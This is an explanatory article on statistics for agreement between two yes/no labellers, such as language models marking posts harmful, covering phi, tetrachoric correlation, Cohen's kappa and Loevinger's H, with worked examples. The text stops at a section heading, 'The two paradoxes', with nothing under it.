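# Measuring agreement between yes/no labels: what Pearson correlation misses and which statistics to report

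## Setting out two labellers' answers in a table

Interrater agreement is the extent to which two or more people, instruments or programs give the same items the same labels. Doctors have long measured it to check whether two of them reach the same diagnosis from the same X-rays, and AI researchers now measure it on language models. The simplest case has two labellers and two labels, yes and no. Statisticians have proposed single-number summaries of this case since at least 1900. They still disagree about which to use, partly because the summaries behave differently when one label is rare.

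A labeller is whatever assigns the yes or no, which can be a person, a model, or a model playing a persona described in the prompt. Civelli, Bernardelle and colleagues (2025), in *Ideology-Based LLMs for Content Moderation*, found that personas with different political leanings differ in how readily they label content harmful.

### The two-by-two table

Suppose two models read the same 1,000 social media posts and mark each one harmful (yes) or not harmful (no). Each post falls into one of four groups, and a two-by-two table shows how many posts are in each group.

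| | Second labeller: yes | Second labeller: no | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **First labeller: yes** | *a* | *b* | *a* + *b* |
| **First labeller: no** | *c* | *d* | *c* + *d* |
| **Total** | *a* + *c* | *b* + *d* | *n* |

*a* counts the posts that both labellers mark yes, *b* those that only the first marks yes, *c* those that only the second marks yes, and *d* those that neither marks yes. The four counts add up to *n*, here 1,000. Some authors divide the counts by *n* and work with proportions, which makes no real difference.

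The totals in the margins give each labeller's yes-rate, the share of items it marks yes: (*a* + *b*)/*n* for the first and (*a* + *c*)/*n* for the second. Much of the literature calls this the base rate or prevalence. It depends on the items as much as on the labeller. *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (Majumdar, Paul and colleagues, 2026) covers almost exactly the task above, using posts from the social network Bluesky. Its human annotators judged 2.7% of 1,000 random posts unsafe. The same annotators judged 83.7% unsafe among posts that Bluesky's moderation service had already flagged, and 34.6% among unflagged posts chosen for their similarity to flagged ones.

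Raw agreement is the share of items with matching labels, (*a* + *d*)/*n*. It is also called the simple matching coefficient (Warrens, 2008, *On association coefficients for 2X2 tables*) and the "agreement rate" (*MISHAP-Bench*, 2026, a test of hallucination in audio-language models). Bland's *Assessing agreement using Cohen's kappa* gives an example in which 94 schoolchildren answered the question "Have you ever smoked a cigarette?" twice, once on a questionnaire and once in an interview. Here the two occasions take the place of two labellers. Of the children, 61 answered yes both times, 2 only on the questionnaire, 6 only in the interview, and 25 neither time. Raw agreement is therefore (61 + 25)/94, or 91.5%. The yes-rates are 67% on the questionnaire and 71% in the interview.

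### Agreement, association and accuracy

Someone who asks how well two labellers agree may mean any of three things: whether their labels match (agreement), whether one labeller's labels help to predict the other's (association), or whether the labels are right (accuracy). The same labels can score high on one of these and low on another.

Adejumo, Heumann and Toutenburg (2004), in *A review of agreement measure as a subset of association measure*, distinguish association from agreement. Perfect association requires only that one label lets you predict the other, while agreement requires the two labels to be identical. For example, if one labeller always gives the opposite answer to the other, you can predict one label from the other without error, even though the two never match.

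A milder case is commoner. Take ten posts. A strict labeller marks three of them harmful, and a lenient-triggered one marks the same three plus four more:

| | Second: yes | Second: no |
|---|---|---|
| **First: yes** | 3 | 0 |
| **First: no** | 4 | 3 |

The second labeller marks yes on every post that the first marks yes. The association is as strong as these two yes-rates permit, yet the labels differ on four posts out of ten. Psychologists who build tests call this a Guttman pair, in which everyone who passes the harder item also passes the easier one.

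The Bluesky data contain real pairs of this kind. Shieldstral, a small model built to detect unsafe content, flagged 34% of the random posts. It flagged 96% of the posts that human annotators had judged unsafe and roughly a third of those they had judged safe, so its labels carry information about theirs. But the annotators had judged only 7% of its flagged posts unsafe, so it disagreed with them on more than 300 of every 1,000 posts. Bluesky's own moderation service flagged only random posts that the annotators had judged unsafe, but it missed 88% of the unsafe ones. Because unsafe posts are so rare, it disagreed with the annotators on only about 2% of all posts.

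Agresti (1992), in *Modeling Patterns of Agreement and Disagreement*, splits agreement into two components. Strong agreement needs both a strong positive association between the labels and similar yes-rates. Neither is enough alone, since two labellers can have identical yes-rates even when their labels are unrelated. Strong association doesn't guarantee agreement on graded scales either. *Judge's Verdict* (2025), a study of language models as graders, points out that a model's scores could correlate perfectly with human scores even if the model were systematically harsh or lenient. Yes/no labels can't all shift by a constant amount, so a harsh labeller instead gives extra yeses, as in the ten-post table.

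Accuracy depends on the correct answer for each item, which the table does not include. With only two possible labels, exactly one labeller is wrong when they disagree, and both are right or both are wrong when they agree. Suppose each labels 900 of 1,000 posts correctly, an accuracy of 90%. Their raw agreement is 100% if they mislabel the same 100 posts, but 80% if they have no mistakes in common.

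Language models do share mistakes. The study *The Digital Afterlife of Empires* (2026) put 3,000 yes/no items about the features of writing systems to four models, and on 172 of them all four gave the same wrong answer. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, looked at multiple-choice questions, where two models can be wrong in different ways. On one leaderboard, pairs of models that both erred chose the same wrong option about 60% of the time, when random choice among the wrong options would give a third. (For yes/no labels the figure would be 100% by construction, since there is only one wrong answer to give.)

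In *Agreement Is Not Validity*, Cohn, Fonteles and colleagues (2026) had three models sort 100 excerpts from mathematics tutoring into six categories of student difficulty. On Cohen's kappa, an agreement coefficient with a maximum of 1, the models scored between 0.755 and 0.781 with one another but only 0.524 to 0.597 with the human reference labels. The reference labels deserve some caution, because the two human raters scored only 0.588 with each other before they discussed the 29 excerpts on which they differed. Even so, the models shared a reading of the excerpts that the people did not, and comparing the models only with one another would not have shown this.

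### Labellers who ignore the posts

Some labels match by chance. Statisticians estimate how many by comparing the table with the one they would expect if the two labellers' answers were unrelated.

If both models answered at random, independently of each other, with a 20% chance of yes on each post, the first would mark about 200 of the 1,000 posts yes. The second would mark yes on about 20% of those 200 posts, which is 40, and on about 20% of the other 800, which is 160. The expected table is *a* = 40, *b* = 160, *c* = 160, *d* = 640. In this table the models agree on 68% of the posts, mostly because both usually answer no.

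This is statistical independence: one labeller's answer leaves the probability of the other's unchanged. It does not mean that the labellers worked separately. Two careful people in separate rooms will produce strongly dependent labels, because both respond to the same posts. Independence is a baseline, and Adejumo and colleagues question how informative it is about real labellers, who are never independent in this sense.

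The expected count in any cell is its row total times its column total, divided by *n*, so the yes/yes cell has an expected count of (*a* + *b*)(*a* + *c*)/*n*. Warrens describes another way to get this count, which is to keep the first labeller's answers in place, shuffle the second labeller's answers among the posts in every possible order, and average the yes/yes count over all the shuffles. Shuffling keeps each labeller's yes-rate the same but removes any link between the second labeller's answers and the posts.

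A little algebra shows how far a real table lies from this baseline. Since *n* = *a* + *b* + *c* + *d*,

*a* − (*a* + *b*)(*a* + *c*)/*n* = (*ad* − *bc*)/*n*.

The no/no cell exceeds its expected count by the same amount, and each disagreement cell falls short by that amount. This amount therefore describes the whole departure from independence, and it is zero exactly when *ad* = *bc*.

Bland applies the rule to an invented example. Observer A labels 100 subjects and marks 20 of them yes. Three other observers label the same subjects.

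| Pair | *a*, *b*, *c*, *d* | Expected under independence | Raw agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 10, 10, 10, 70 | 4, 16, 16, 64 | 80% |
| A and C | 0, 20, 0, 80 | 0, 20, 0, 80 | 80% |
| A and D | 4, 16, 16, 64 | 4, 16, 16, 64 | 68% |

Observer C marks everything no and matches A exactly as often as B does. But the counts for A and C equal those expected under independence, and so do the counts for A and D. Only B's labels are associated with A's. A and B share 10 yeses, compared with the 4 expected under independence.

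The chi-square test, the standard test of independence, also uses the gaps between observed and expected counts. Banerjee, Capozzoli and colleagues (1999), in *Beyond kappa*, reject it as a measure of agreement because any departure from independence raises chi-square, including more disagreement than expected. Two labellers that always disagreed would have a very high chi-square.

The raw agreement expected under independence is the sum of the two expected matching cells divided by *n*. If the labellers' yes-rates are *p*₁ and *p*₂, it equals *p*₁*p*₂ + (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂), the formula that *MISHAP-Bench* uses for pairs of evaluators. This expected agreement is 50% when both yes-rates are 50%, and it rises towards 100% as yes becomes rarer for both labellers.

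### Three tables with 40 disagreements each

Three invented pairs of labellers each label 1,000 posts. Each pair disagrees on 40 posts, 20 in each direction, so its raw agreement is 96% and its two labellers have the same yes-rate.

| | *a* | *b* | *c* | *d* | Yes-rate of each labeller | Expected *a*, *b*, *c*, *d* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Table A** | 480 | 20 | 20 | 480 | 50% | 250, 250, 250, 250 |
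| **Table B** | 80 | 20 | 20 | 880 | 10% | 10, 90, 90, 810 |
| **Table C** | 10 | 20 | 20 | 950 | 3% | 0.9, 29.1, 29.1, 940.9 |

Table A might come from a test set deliberately balanced to contain as many harmful posts as harmless ones. Table C resembles a random sample of a platform's posts, since annotators judged 2.7% of random Bluesky posts unsafe. Majumdar and colleagues report very high agreement between models on those random posts and attribute it largely to the safe content, which most models label safe.

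The two labellers disagree on 40 posts in each of the three tables, so anyone reviewing the mismatches by hand has the same number to check. But they agree far less on which posts are harmful in Table C than in Table A. In Table A, the first labeller marks 500 posts harmful and the second agrees on 480 of them, whereas in Table C the first marks 30 and the second agrees on 10. The Pearson correlation also differs across the three tables.

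## What Pearson correlation does to yes/no labels

The Pearson correlation is 0.92 in Table A, 0.78 in Table B and 0.31 in Table C, even though the labellers disagree on 40 of 1,000 posts in each table. The drop follows algebraically from the formula.

### From Pearson's formula to phi

The Pearson correlation of two lists of numbers is their covariance divided by the product of their standard deviations. It runs from −1 to 1 and measures how closely the pairs of numbers follow a straight line. Labels aren't numbers, so the usual step is to code yes as 1 and no as 0. Each part of the formula then becomes simple:

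- The mean of a labeller's labels is its yes-rate, *p*₁ or *p*₂.
- The variance is *p*(1 − *p*). A variance is the mean of the squares minus the square of the mean, and squaring a 0 or a 1 leaves it unchanged.
- The product of two labels is 1 only where both labellers say yes. Its mean is *a*/*n*, so the covariance is *a*/*n* − *p*₁*p*₂.

That covariance is the yes/yes cell's excess over independence divided by *n*, so it equals (*ad* − *bc*)/*n*². Dividing by the two standard deviations cancels *n* and leaves

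phi = (*ad* − *bc*) / √((*a* + *b*)(*c* + *d*)(*a* + *c*)(*b* + *d*)).

The Pearson correlation of two yes/no variables is called phi. It is 1 when all labels match, −1 when none do, and 0 when the table has the counts expected if the two sets of labels were independent. For the 94 schoolchildren who answered the smoking question twice, phi is (61 × 25 − 2 × 6)/√(63 × 31 × 67 × 27), or 0.80, and raw agreement is 91.5%.

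*The Phi-coefficient, the Tetrachoric Correlation Coefficient, and the Pearson-Yule Debate* (Ekström, 2011) proves that replacing 0 and 1 with any other pair of numbers gives the same phi, apart from a possible change of sign. Swapping yes and no for both labellers also leaves phi unchanged, so a rare no has the same effect as a rare yes.

Statisticians were slow to accept this number as a correlation. The British statistician George Udny Yule derived it as above. In *On the Methods of Measuring Association Between Two Attributes* (1912), he admits that he printed the same expression in 1900 without recognising it. The anthropologist Franz Boas pointed out the connection in 1909. Karl Pearson, after whom the correlation is named, replied that the number was not a true correlation between the two variables.

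### Why 40 disagreements weigh more when yes is rare

Suppose both labellers have the same yes-rate *p*, and let δ be the share of posts on which they disagree. Equal yes-rates force *b* = *c*, so each disagreement cell holds a share δ/2 of the posts, and the yes/yes cell holds *p* − δ/2. The covariance is then *p* − δ/2 − *p*², which is *p*(1 − *p*) − δ/2. Both standard deviations are √(*p*(1 − *p*)), so their product is *p*(1 − *p*). Therefore

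phi = 1 − δ / (2*p*(1 − *p*)).

Two unrelated labellers with the same yes-rate *p* would disagree on a share 2*p*(1 − *p*) of posts. Phi is one minus the ratio of the actual share of disagreements to this expected share.

| | Yes-rate | Disagreements | Expected if unrelated | Phi | Second says yes when first says yes | Second says yes when first says no |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Table A** | 50% | 40 | 500 | 0.92 | 96% | 4% |
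| **Table B** | 10% | 40 | 180 | 0.78 | 80% | 2.2% |
| **Table C** | 3% | 40 | 58.2 | 0.31 | 33% | 2.1% |

Two labellers who rarely say yes can't disagree often, even if they ignore the posts, because both will say no to nearly everything. The 40 disagreements are 8% of the number expected from unrelated labellers in Table A, but 69% in Table C.

The last two columns give another way to see it. When the yes-rates are equal, phi is the gap between them: 96% minus 4% in Table A, 33% minus 2% in Table C. A yes from the first labeller in Table C makes a yes from the second far likelier than usual, but the second still says no two times out of three. (When the yes-rates differ, there are two such gaps, one for predicting each labeller from the other. Yule showed that the size of phi is the square root of their product.)

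So the same raw agreement can give very different values of phi. With equal yes-rates and 96% agreement, phi can range from −0.02, when each labeller marks 20 posts in 1,000 as yes and they have none in common, to 0.92, when half the labels are yes. Two labellers with a yes-rate of 3% could disagree on at most 4 posts in 1,000 and still match the phi of Table A. Cohen's kappa falls in much the same way when yes labels are rare.

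The choice of posts can therefore change phi even if the models stay the same. For example, suppose two models each mark 90% of harmful posts and 5% of harmless ones, with independent errors within each type of post. On a test set in which half the posts are harmful, they agree on 86% of posts and phi is 0.72. On a sample in which 3% are harmful, agreement rises to 90% but phi falls to 0.30, because most of each model's yes labels are now false alarms, which the two models share only by chance.

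Yule found this problem in records of smallpox patients, where the two yes/no variables were whether a patient had been vaccinated and whether they recovered, instead of two labellers' answers. Phi was 0.48 in Sheffield, 0.41 in two London hospitals and 0.23 in Leicester, where only 21 of 357 patients died. To compare the three places on equal terms, Yule multiplied the rows and columns of each table by constants until half the patients were vaccinated and half had died. This leaves the odds ratio *ad*/*bc* unchanged. Phi rose to 0.63 in Sheffield, 0.50 in London and 0.57 in Leicester, which moved Leicester from last place to second.

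Rescaling a table of language models' labels in the same way describes a sample that nobody has collected. The rescaled table is a good guide to that sample only if the odds ratio stays the same as the yes-rate changes. The two invented models have an odds ratio of 39 on the balanced test set and 10 on the sample with few harmful posts, so even after rescaling they would appear less closely associated on the second.

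### When one labeller says yes more often

Phi can reach 1 only if both labellers have the same yes-rate, but that rate can be low. If two labellers each mark 3% of posts as yes and choose the same posts, phi is 1.

Let the first labeller be the stricter one, so that *p*₁ is below *p*₂. The two can't share more yeses than the stricter one gives, so the yes/yes share is at most *p*₁. At that limit the covariance is *p*₁ − *p*₁*p*₂, or *p*₁(1 − *p*₂), and dividing by the standard deviations gives the highest phi that these yes-rates allow:

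ceiling = √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₂) / (*p*₂(1 − *p*₁))).

Table D shows a pair at the ceiling.

| **Table D** | Second: yes | Second: no | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **First: yes** | 50 | 0 | 50 |
| **First: no** | 150 | 800 | 950 |
| **Total** | 200 | 800 | 1,000 |

The yes-rates are 5% and 20%, and raw agreement is 85%. Phi is 40,000/√(50 × 950 × 200 × 800), which is 0.46. The ceiling, the highest phi possible with these yes-rates, is √(0.05 × 0.80/(0.20 × 0.95)), also 0.46. Phi reaches the ceiling because the second labeller marked yes every item that the first did.

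A small difference in yes-rates lowers the maximum possible phi more when yes is rare, because the maximum depends on the ratio between the two sets' odds of a yes, not on the difference in percentage points. The maximum is 0.98 for yes-rates of 50% and 51%, but 0.70 for 1% and 2%.

Bluesky's own moderation service, for example, flagged none of the randomly sampled posts that the annotators had judged safe, so its phi of roughly 0.34 is the highest possible for the number of posts it flagged. It could have raised phi only by flagging more of the unsafe posts.

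When *a*, *d* and the total number of disagreements are fixed, phi is lower for balanced disagreement than for one-sided disagreement. Suppose the labellers in Table D still disagreed on 150 posts, but 75 in each direction, with the same 50 shared yeses and 800 shared noes. Their yes-rates would both be 12.5%, so the ceiling would be 1, but phi would drop from 0.46 to 0.31. Spreading the disagreements over both cells raises *bc*, which lowers the numerator of phi and raises the denominator.

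Some researchers divide phi by its ceiling, so that a pair like the one in Table D scores 1. The result, Loevinger's *H*, makes sense for finding Guttman pairs among test items, which is how psychologists use it. As a measure of agreement it would mislead, because it would give a perfect score to two models that disagree on 150 posts. Warrens argues that if different yes-rates are themselves a form of disagreement, an agreement coefficient should stay below 1 when the rates differ. Yule considered both kinds of coefficient legitimate.

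Phi also has a lower limit that depends on how common yes is. Ekström notes that when both labellers say yes to 20% of posts, phi can't fall below −0.25. At 3%, the limit is −0.03. When yes is rare, a phi just below zero may therefore come from two labellers who never say yes to the same post.

### Constant labels and rank correlations

If a labeller never says yes, like Bland's observer C, the labels have no variance and phi becomes 0/0. Weisstein, in *Phi Coefficient*, therefore gives the range of phi only for tables whose row and column totals are all positive. Vargha, Rudas and colleagues (1996), in *Dichotomization, Partial Correlation, and Conditional Independence*, say that the correlation with a constant is, strictly speaking, undefined, whereas Ekström sets it to zero by convention.

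Suppose someone averages phi over many pairs of personas, and a few personas never say yes. Phi is undefined for any pair that includes one of them. Dropping those pairs leaves an average over only the personas that vary. Entering zeros pulls the average toward zero, and two personas that both said no to every item would get a zero even though their labels match completely. It is safest to count these pairs and report them separately.

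Switching to a rank correlation doesn't help, because on yes/no data the common ones equal phi. Spearman's correlation, for example, is the Pearson correlation of the ranks. A labeller's yeses all tie with one another, as do the noes, so there are only two distinct ranks. Ranking therefore just recodes yes and no as two different numbers, which doesn't change the Pearson correlation.

Kendall's tau-b compares pairs of items, but with yes/no labels it also equals phi. Two posts form a concordant pair if both labellers put them in the same order. With yes/no labels this requires one yes/yes post and one no/no post, so there are *ad* concordant pairs. A discordant pair combines a post that only the first labeller marked yes with one that only the second did, so there are *bc* discordant pairs. Tau-b, like phi, divides *ad* − *bc* by the square root of (*a* + *b*)(*c* + *d*)(*a* + *c*)(*b* +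 *d*). The product of the first two factors is the number of pairs in which the first labeller gave the two posts different labels, and the product of the last two is the same count for the second labeller.

### When a cutoff turns scores into labels

Many models produce a score that is then converted to a yes/no label. For example, a moderation model may rate a post's harmfulness from 0 to 100, and its operator picks a cutoff above which the label is yes. Two models can have highly correlated scores but less correlated labels, because a label shows only whether the score is above the cutoff.

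Vargha and colleagues work out the loss for one case. They assume that the two sets of scores are jointly normal, meaning that they follow the two-dimensional version of the bell curve, with a correlation of ρ. Each cutoff is at the median, so half of each model's labels are yes. A known result puts the probability that both scores exceed their medians at 1/4 + arcsin(ρ)/(2π), with the angle in radians. The probability that both fall below is the same. Raw agreement is therefore 1/2 + arcsin(ρ)/π, and since phi equals 1 − 2δ when *p* is one half,

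phi = (2/π) · arcsin(ρ).

A correlation of 0.9 between the scores becomes a phi of 0.71 between the labels, with 86% raw agreement. A correlation of 0.5 becomes 0.33. Only a perfect correlation stays the same. An older textbook rule multiplied every score correlation by 0.637. Vargha and colleagues point out that this can't be right, because identical scores cut at the same point give identical labels, which have a phi of 1.

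When the cutoffs are not at the median, phi has no simple formula, but it can be computed numerically. If the scores correlate at 0.9 and each model flags its top 3%, then each flags 30 of every 1,000 posts, and both flag about 18 of the same posts. Raw agreement is 97.6% and phi is 0.59. The models rank posts just as similarly as they did with median cutoffs, where phi was 0.71, so phi fell only because the cutoffs moved.

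Ulrich and Wirtz, in *On the correlation of a naturally and an artificially dichotomized variable*, calculate how the correlation changes when a cutoff turns only one of the two variables into yes/no labels. In one of their examples, the cases divide equally into two groups. Scores average 0 in one group and 4 in the other, with a standard deviation of 1.5 within each, and the correlation between group and score is 0.80. Phi between group and yes/no label is 0.22 with a cutoff of −2, 0.57 with a cutoff of 0 and 0.82 with a cutoff of 2. It falls again at higher cutoffs. Depending on its position, a cutoff can remove most of the correlation or raise it slightly.

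Using different cutoffs for the two models can also put a ceiling below 1 on phi. Suppose each post gets the same score from both models, but one operator flags the top 5% of posts and the other flags the top 20%. Table D shows the resulting labels, which have a phi of 0.46 even though the scores correlate perfectly. Anyone who has the scores should compare them too, because the labels alone can't distinguish a difference in cutoffs from a difference in how the models rank posts near the cutoffs.

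### The tetrachoric correlation

In 1900 Pearson proposed a way to estimate the correlation between two scores from the two-by-two table alone. Statisticians now call this estimate the tetrachoric correlation. It assumes that each label is yes when a hidden score is above a cutoff, and that the two hidden scores are jointly normal. The yes-rates determine the cutoffs. For a yes-rate of 10%, the cutoff is the point with 10% of a bell curve above it. A computer then searches for the correlation ρ between the hidden scores at which the share of items above both cutoffs equals the observed *a*/*n*.

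| | Raw agreement | Phi | Tetrachoric correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Table A** | 96% | 0.92 | 0.99 |
| **Table B** | 96% | 0.78 | 0.96 |
| **Table C** | 96% | 0.31 | 0.69 |
| **Table D** | 85% | 0.46 | 1 |

The tetrachoric correlation is higher than phi in all four tables and falls less as yes becomes rare. Because it still falls, cutting scores in two doesn't fully explain the difference between Tables A and C. On Pearson's assumptions, the labellers' hidden scores are also less correlated in Table C.

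These estimates depend on the normal model, which we can't test from a two-by-two table. Once *n* is known, the table contains three free numbers, and the method uses all three to set two cutoffs and a correlation. Every table therefore fits the model, whether or not the hidden scores are normal or even exist.

The tetrachoric correlation can also mislead when a cell is empty. It is exactly 1 for Table D because *b* is zero, and exactly −1 for a table with no shared yeses. If two unrelated labellers each mark 3 of 100 posts, the expected number of shared yeses is 0.09, so usually there are none. The tetrachoric correlation is then −1, as if the labellers were perfectly opposed, while phi is −0.03. Ekström considers this an advantage of phi. Brown and Benedetti found significant bias in the tetrachoric estimate when the smallest cell holds fewer than 5 items, as the yes/yes cell often does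 when labels are rare.

### Pearson and Yule on hidden quantities

Pearson and his former student Yule quarreled over whether such hidden scores exist. Pearson had applied the tetrachoric correlation to smallpox data, treating recovery or death as a sign of how well a patient could resist the disease. Yule objected that the dead "are all equally dead", and that every unvaccinated patient is equally unvaccinated. When the categories are naturally separate, phi is already the correlation, and a hidden normal variable is an unnecessary hypothesis that nobody can check.

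Pearson and his colleague David Heron replied in a 1913 paper of almost 200 pages. In the passages that Ekström quotes, they argue that recovery and death stand for the severity of the attack, and that both this severity and the immunity conferred by vaccination are continuous. They ask whether Yule regards death "as the addition of one unit to recovery".

Yule also tested the tetrachoric correlation on categories that clearly did have something continuous behind them. The method is meant to recover one underlying correlation, so if the normal assumption held, moving the cutoff would leave the result roughly unchanged. In the 1901 census of England and Wales, the actual correlation between the ages of husbands and wives was 0.91 across 5.3 million couples. The tetrachoric correlation ranged from 0.78 to 0.97, depending on the ages at which Yule divided husbands and wives into younger and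 older. Sampling error can't explain that spread with so many couples. For the eye colours of fathers and sons, arranged from light to dark, the tetrachoric correlation ranged from 0.27 to 0.58.

A century later, Ekström tried to reconcile the two sides. For fixed yes-rates, each value of phi corresponds to exactly one tetrachoric correlation, the two rise together, and both are zero when the labels are independent. Ekström concludes that the choice between them is in principle a matter of preference.

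That holds for tables with the same yes-rates, but not for comparing tables whose yes-rates differ. Ekström reprints two of Pearson's data sets that phi and the tetrachoric correlation rank in opposite orders. Phi is 0.29 for vaccination and recovery from smallpox and 0.31 for antitoxin and recovery from diphtheria, while the tetrachoric correlations are about 0.6 and 0.5. The same reversal could happen when comparing a pair of strict personas with a pair of lenient ones.

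According to Ulrich and Wirtz, the psychometric literature mostly favours phi for naturally separate categories and the tetrachoric correlation for categories created by a cutoff. With language models, researchers can often do better by recording the model's scores or its probability of answering yes, when available, and correlating those numbers directly. This requires no assumption about how the numbers are distributed.

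### Does phi understate agreement?

Phi and raw agreement measure different things, so the gap between them doesn't support the common claim that Pearson correlation understates agreement when labels are rare. In Table C, phi is 0.31 and raw agreement is 96%. Raw agreement is the share of posts with matching labels, so 0% means complete disagreement. Phi is zero for unrelated labellers, who would already agree on 94.2% of the posts in Table C. The actual labellers agree on 96%, which is 31% of the way from 94.2% to 100%.

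The value 0.31 is correct as a measure of linear association. Pearson correlation can't miss a curved relationship between yes/no labels, as it can with ordinary measurements, because a yes/no variable has only two values and a straight line can pass exactly through the average outcome at each. Phi is therefore zero only if the labels are independent, and its square is the share of the variation in one labeller's answers that the other's can account for. In Table C that share is about 10%.

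It would be fair to say that phi understates the correlation if the question were about hidden scores and the normal model were true, since the estimate for Table C would then be 0.69 instead of 0.31. It is a mistake, however, to read a phi of 0.31 as a sign that two models disagree on most posts. Reporting the raw agreement beside phi would prevent that misreading.

The low value can be what a researcher needs. Machine-learning researchers widely use phi to compare a classifier's labels with the correct answers. They call it the Matthews correlation coefficient, after the biochemist Brian Matthews, who described it in 1975. They often prefer it to accuracy when one class is much larger than the other, because it uses all four cells and gives no credit for agreement that would arise between unrelated labels.

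The random Bluesky posts show phi's advantage over raw agreement. A classifier that flagged nothing would agree with the annotators on about 97% of them, while Shieldstral, with its many false alarms, agreed on less than 70%. Phi is about 0.22 for Shieldstral and undefined for the classifier that flags nothing, or zero under Ekström's convention. A phi of 0.22 is low, but it distinguishes a model that responds to the content of posts from one that ignores it.

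## Why Cohen's kappa does not remove the effect of rare labels

Jacob Cohen proposed kappa in 1960 to measure how well two people agree when they sort the same items into categories. Researchers often use it when yes is rare because it corrects for chance. This correction makes kappa zero for unrelated labellers, but phi is also zero for them. With yes/no labels, kappa equals phi when the labellers have the same yes-rate and is closer to zero otherwise.

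### Calculating kappa

Kappa compares raw agreement with the agreement expected from unrelated labellers who keep their own yes-rates:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement),

where chance agreement is *p*₁*p*₂ + (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂). For Table B, with counts of 80, 20, 20 and 880, the steps are:

1. Observed agreement is (80 + 880)/1,000, or 0.96.
2. Both yes-rates are 0.10, so chance agreement is 0.10 × 0.10 + 0.90 × 0.90, or 0.82.
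3. The labellers exceed chance by 0.96 − 0.82, or 0.14.
4. The most they could exceed it by is 1 − 0.82, or 0.18.
5. Kappa is 0.14/0.18, or 0.78.

Kappa is 1 when all labels match, zero when agreement equals the chance level, and negative when agreement is lower than that. In Bland's invented example, Observers A and B agree on 80% of subjects and would agree on 68% by chance, so kappa is 0.38. Observers A and C also agree on 80%, but C marks every subject no, which makes chance agreement 80% too, so kappa is zero.

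Kappa's correction for chance gives the same value whether it starts from overall agreement, agreement on yes or agreement on no, a result Warrens credits to Fleiss and Zegers. In Table B, when one labeller says yes, the other does too 80% of the time, compared with 10% for unrelated labellers, and (0.80 − 0.10)/(1 − 0.10) is 0.78. For no, the figures are 97.8% and 90%, which also give 0.78.

### Why kappa is never larger than phi

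Both matching cells exceed their expected counts by (*ad* − *bc*)/*n*, so observed agreement minus chance agreement is 2(*ad* − *bc*)/*n*². The denominator, 1 minus chance agreement, is the share of items on which unrelated labellers would disagree. They disagree when the first says yes and the second no, or the reverse, so

kappa = 2(*ad* − *bc*) / (*n*² [*p*₁(1 − *p*₂) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₁)]).

If the four cells hold shares instead of counts, *n* is 1 and drops out. Now call the two terms in the square brackets *u* and *v*, and write *C* for the covariance (*ad* − *bc*)/*n*². The product *uv* equals *p*₁(1 − *p*₁) × *p*₂(1 − *p*₂), which is the product of the two variances. Therefore

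phi = *C* / √(*uv*) and kappa = *C* / ((*u* + *v*)/2).

Phi divides the covariance by the geometric mean of *u* and *v*, and kappa divides it by their arithmetic mean. The arithmetic mean of two positive numbers is never below the geometric mean, because (√*u* − √*v*)² can't be negative. Kappa therefore has the same sign as phi and is never further from zero. The two means are equal only when *u* = *v*, which happens only when *p*₁ = *p*₂. (If *C* is zero, phi and kappa are both zero whatever the yes-rates.)

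| | Raw agreement | Chance agreement | Phi | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Table A** | 96% | 50% | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| **Table B** | 96% | 82% | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| **Table C** | 96% | 94.2% | 0.31 | 0.31 |
| **Table D** | 85% | 77% | 0.46 | 0.35 |

Phi and kappa are both 0.31 for Table C, so switching to kappa does not correct the value. In Table D, where the yes-rates are 5% and 20%, kappa is lower than phi.

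Kappa as a fraction of phi depends only on the ratio between the two labellers' odds of saying yes. If one labeller's odds are twice the other's, kappa is 94% of phi. If they are four times the other's, it is 80%, and if they are ten times, 57%. For the schoolchildren who answered the smoking question twice, with yes-rates of 67% and 71%, phi and kappa both round to 0.80.

### What kappa adds

Kappa includes a penalty for different yes-rates, because *u* + *v* equals the sum of the two variances plus (*p*₁ − *p*₂)². In Table D the variances add up to 0.2075, and the squared difference between the yes-rates adds 0.0225.

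In this form, kappa looks like a correlation that counts a difference in the rate of yes labels as error. *Estimating rater agreement in 2x2 tables* (1993) states that kappa can be interpreted as both chance-corrected agreement and an intraclass correlation, a type of correlation for repeated measurements of the same thing.

The penalty can be large on real data. Shieldstral flagged far more of the random Bluesky posts than the annotators judged unsafe. Its phi with the annotators is about 0.22, but its kappa is only about 0.1. Bluesky's own moderation service flagged far fewer posts than the annotators judged unsafe, and it has a phi of about 0.34 and a kappa of about 0.21.

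If just one labeller never says yes, phi is undefined but kappa is zero, because the covariance is zero and kappa's denominator is not. This is convenient for a program that compares many personas, but the zero can mislead. For example, if one persona never says yes and another says yes to 2% of items, they agree on 98% of items, yet their kappa is zero. If neither persona ever says yes, chance agreement is 100% and kappa is undefined too.

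Kappa is easier to explain than phi. In Table D, chance agreement is 77%, and a kappa of 0.35 means the labellers' agreement is 35% of the way from there to 100%. Phi has this meaning only when both labellers say yes equally often.

### Dividing by the maximum gives Loevinger's *H*

One labeller in Table D said yes to 5% of posts and the other to 20%, so they must disagree on at least 15% of posts. This limits raw agreement to 85% and kappa to 0.35. Cohen suggested dividing kappa by its maximum in such cases.

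The result is Loevinger's *H*, the same number that we get by dividing phi by its ceiling, as Warrens shows. For fixed yes-rates, phi and kappa are both the covariance multiplied by a constant. The constant cancels when we divide by the maximum, leaving the covariance as a share of the largest covariance that the yes-rates allow:

*H* = (*ad* − *bc*) / the smaller of (*a* + *b*)(*b* + *d*) and (*a* + *c*)(*c* + *d*).

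Warrens proves a more general result about coefficients that increase linearly with raw agreement when the yes-rates are fixed. Rescaling any of them to equal 0 for unrelated labellers and 1 at the highest value the yes-rates allow always gives *H*. These coefficients therefore differ only in where they put 0 and 1.

For Table D, *ad* − *bc* is 50 × 800, or 40,000. The two products are 50 × 800 and 200 × 950, and the smaller is also 40,000, so *H* is 1. That is the right answer if a researcher wants to know whether one model is a stricter version of the other, for example after raising a model's cutoff or telling a persona to flag only the worst cases.

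*H* would greatly overstate Shieldstral's agreement. The model flagged 96% of the unsafe posts and 34% of all posts, so *H* is (0.96 − 0.34)/(1 − 0.34), or 0.94, even though the model raised many false alarms. *H* is also unreliable when the stricter labeller says yes only a few times. If that labeller says yes once and the other says yes to 20% of items at random, *H* equals 1 a fifth of the time.

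### The two paradoxes

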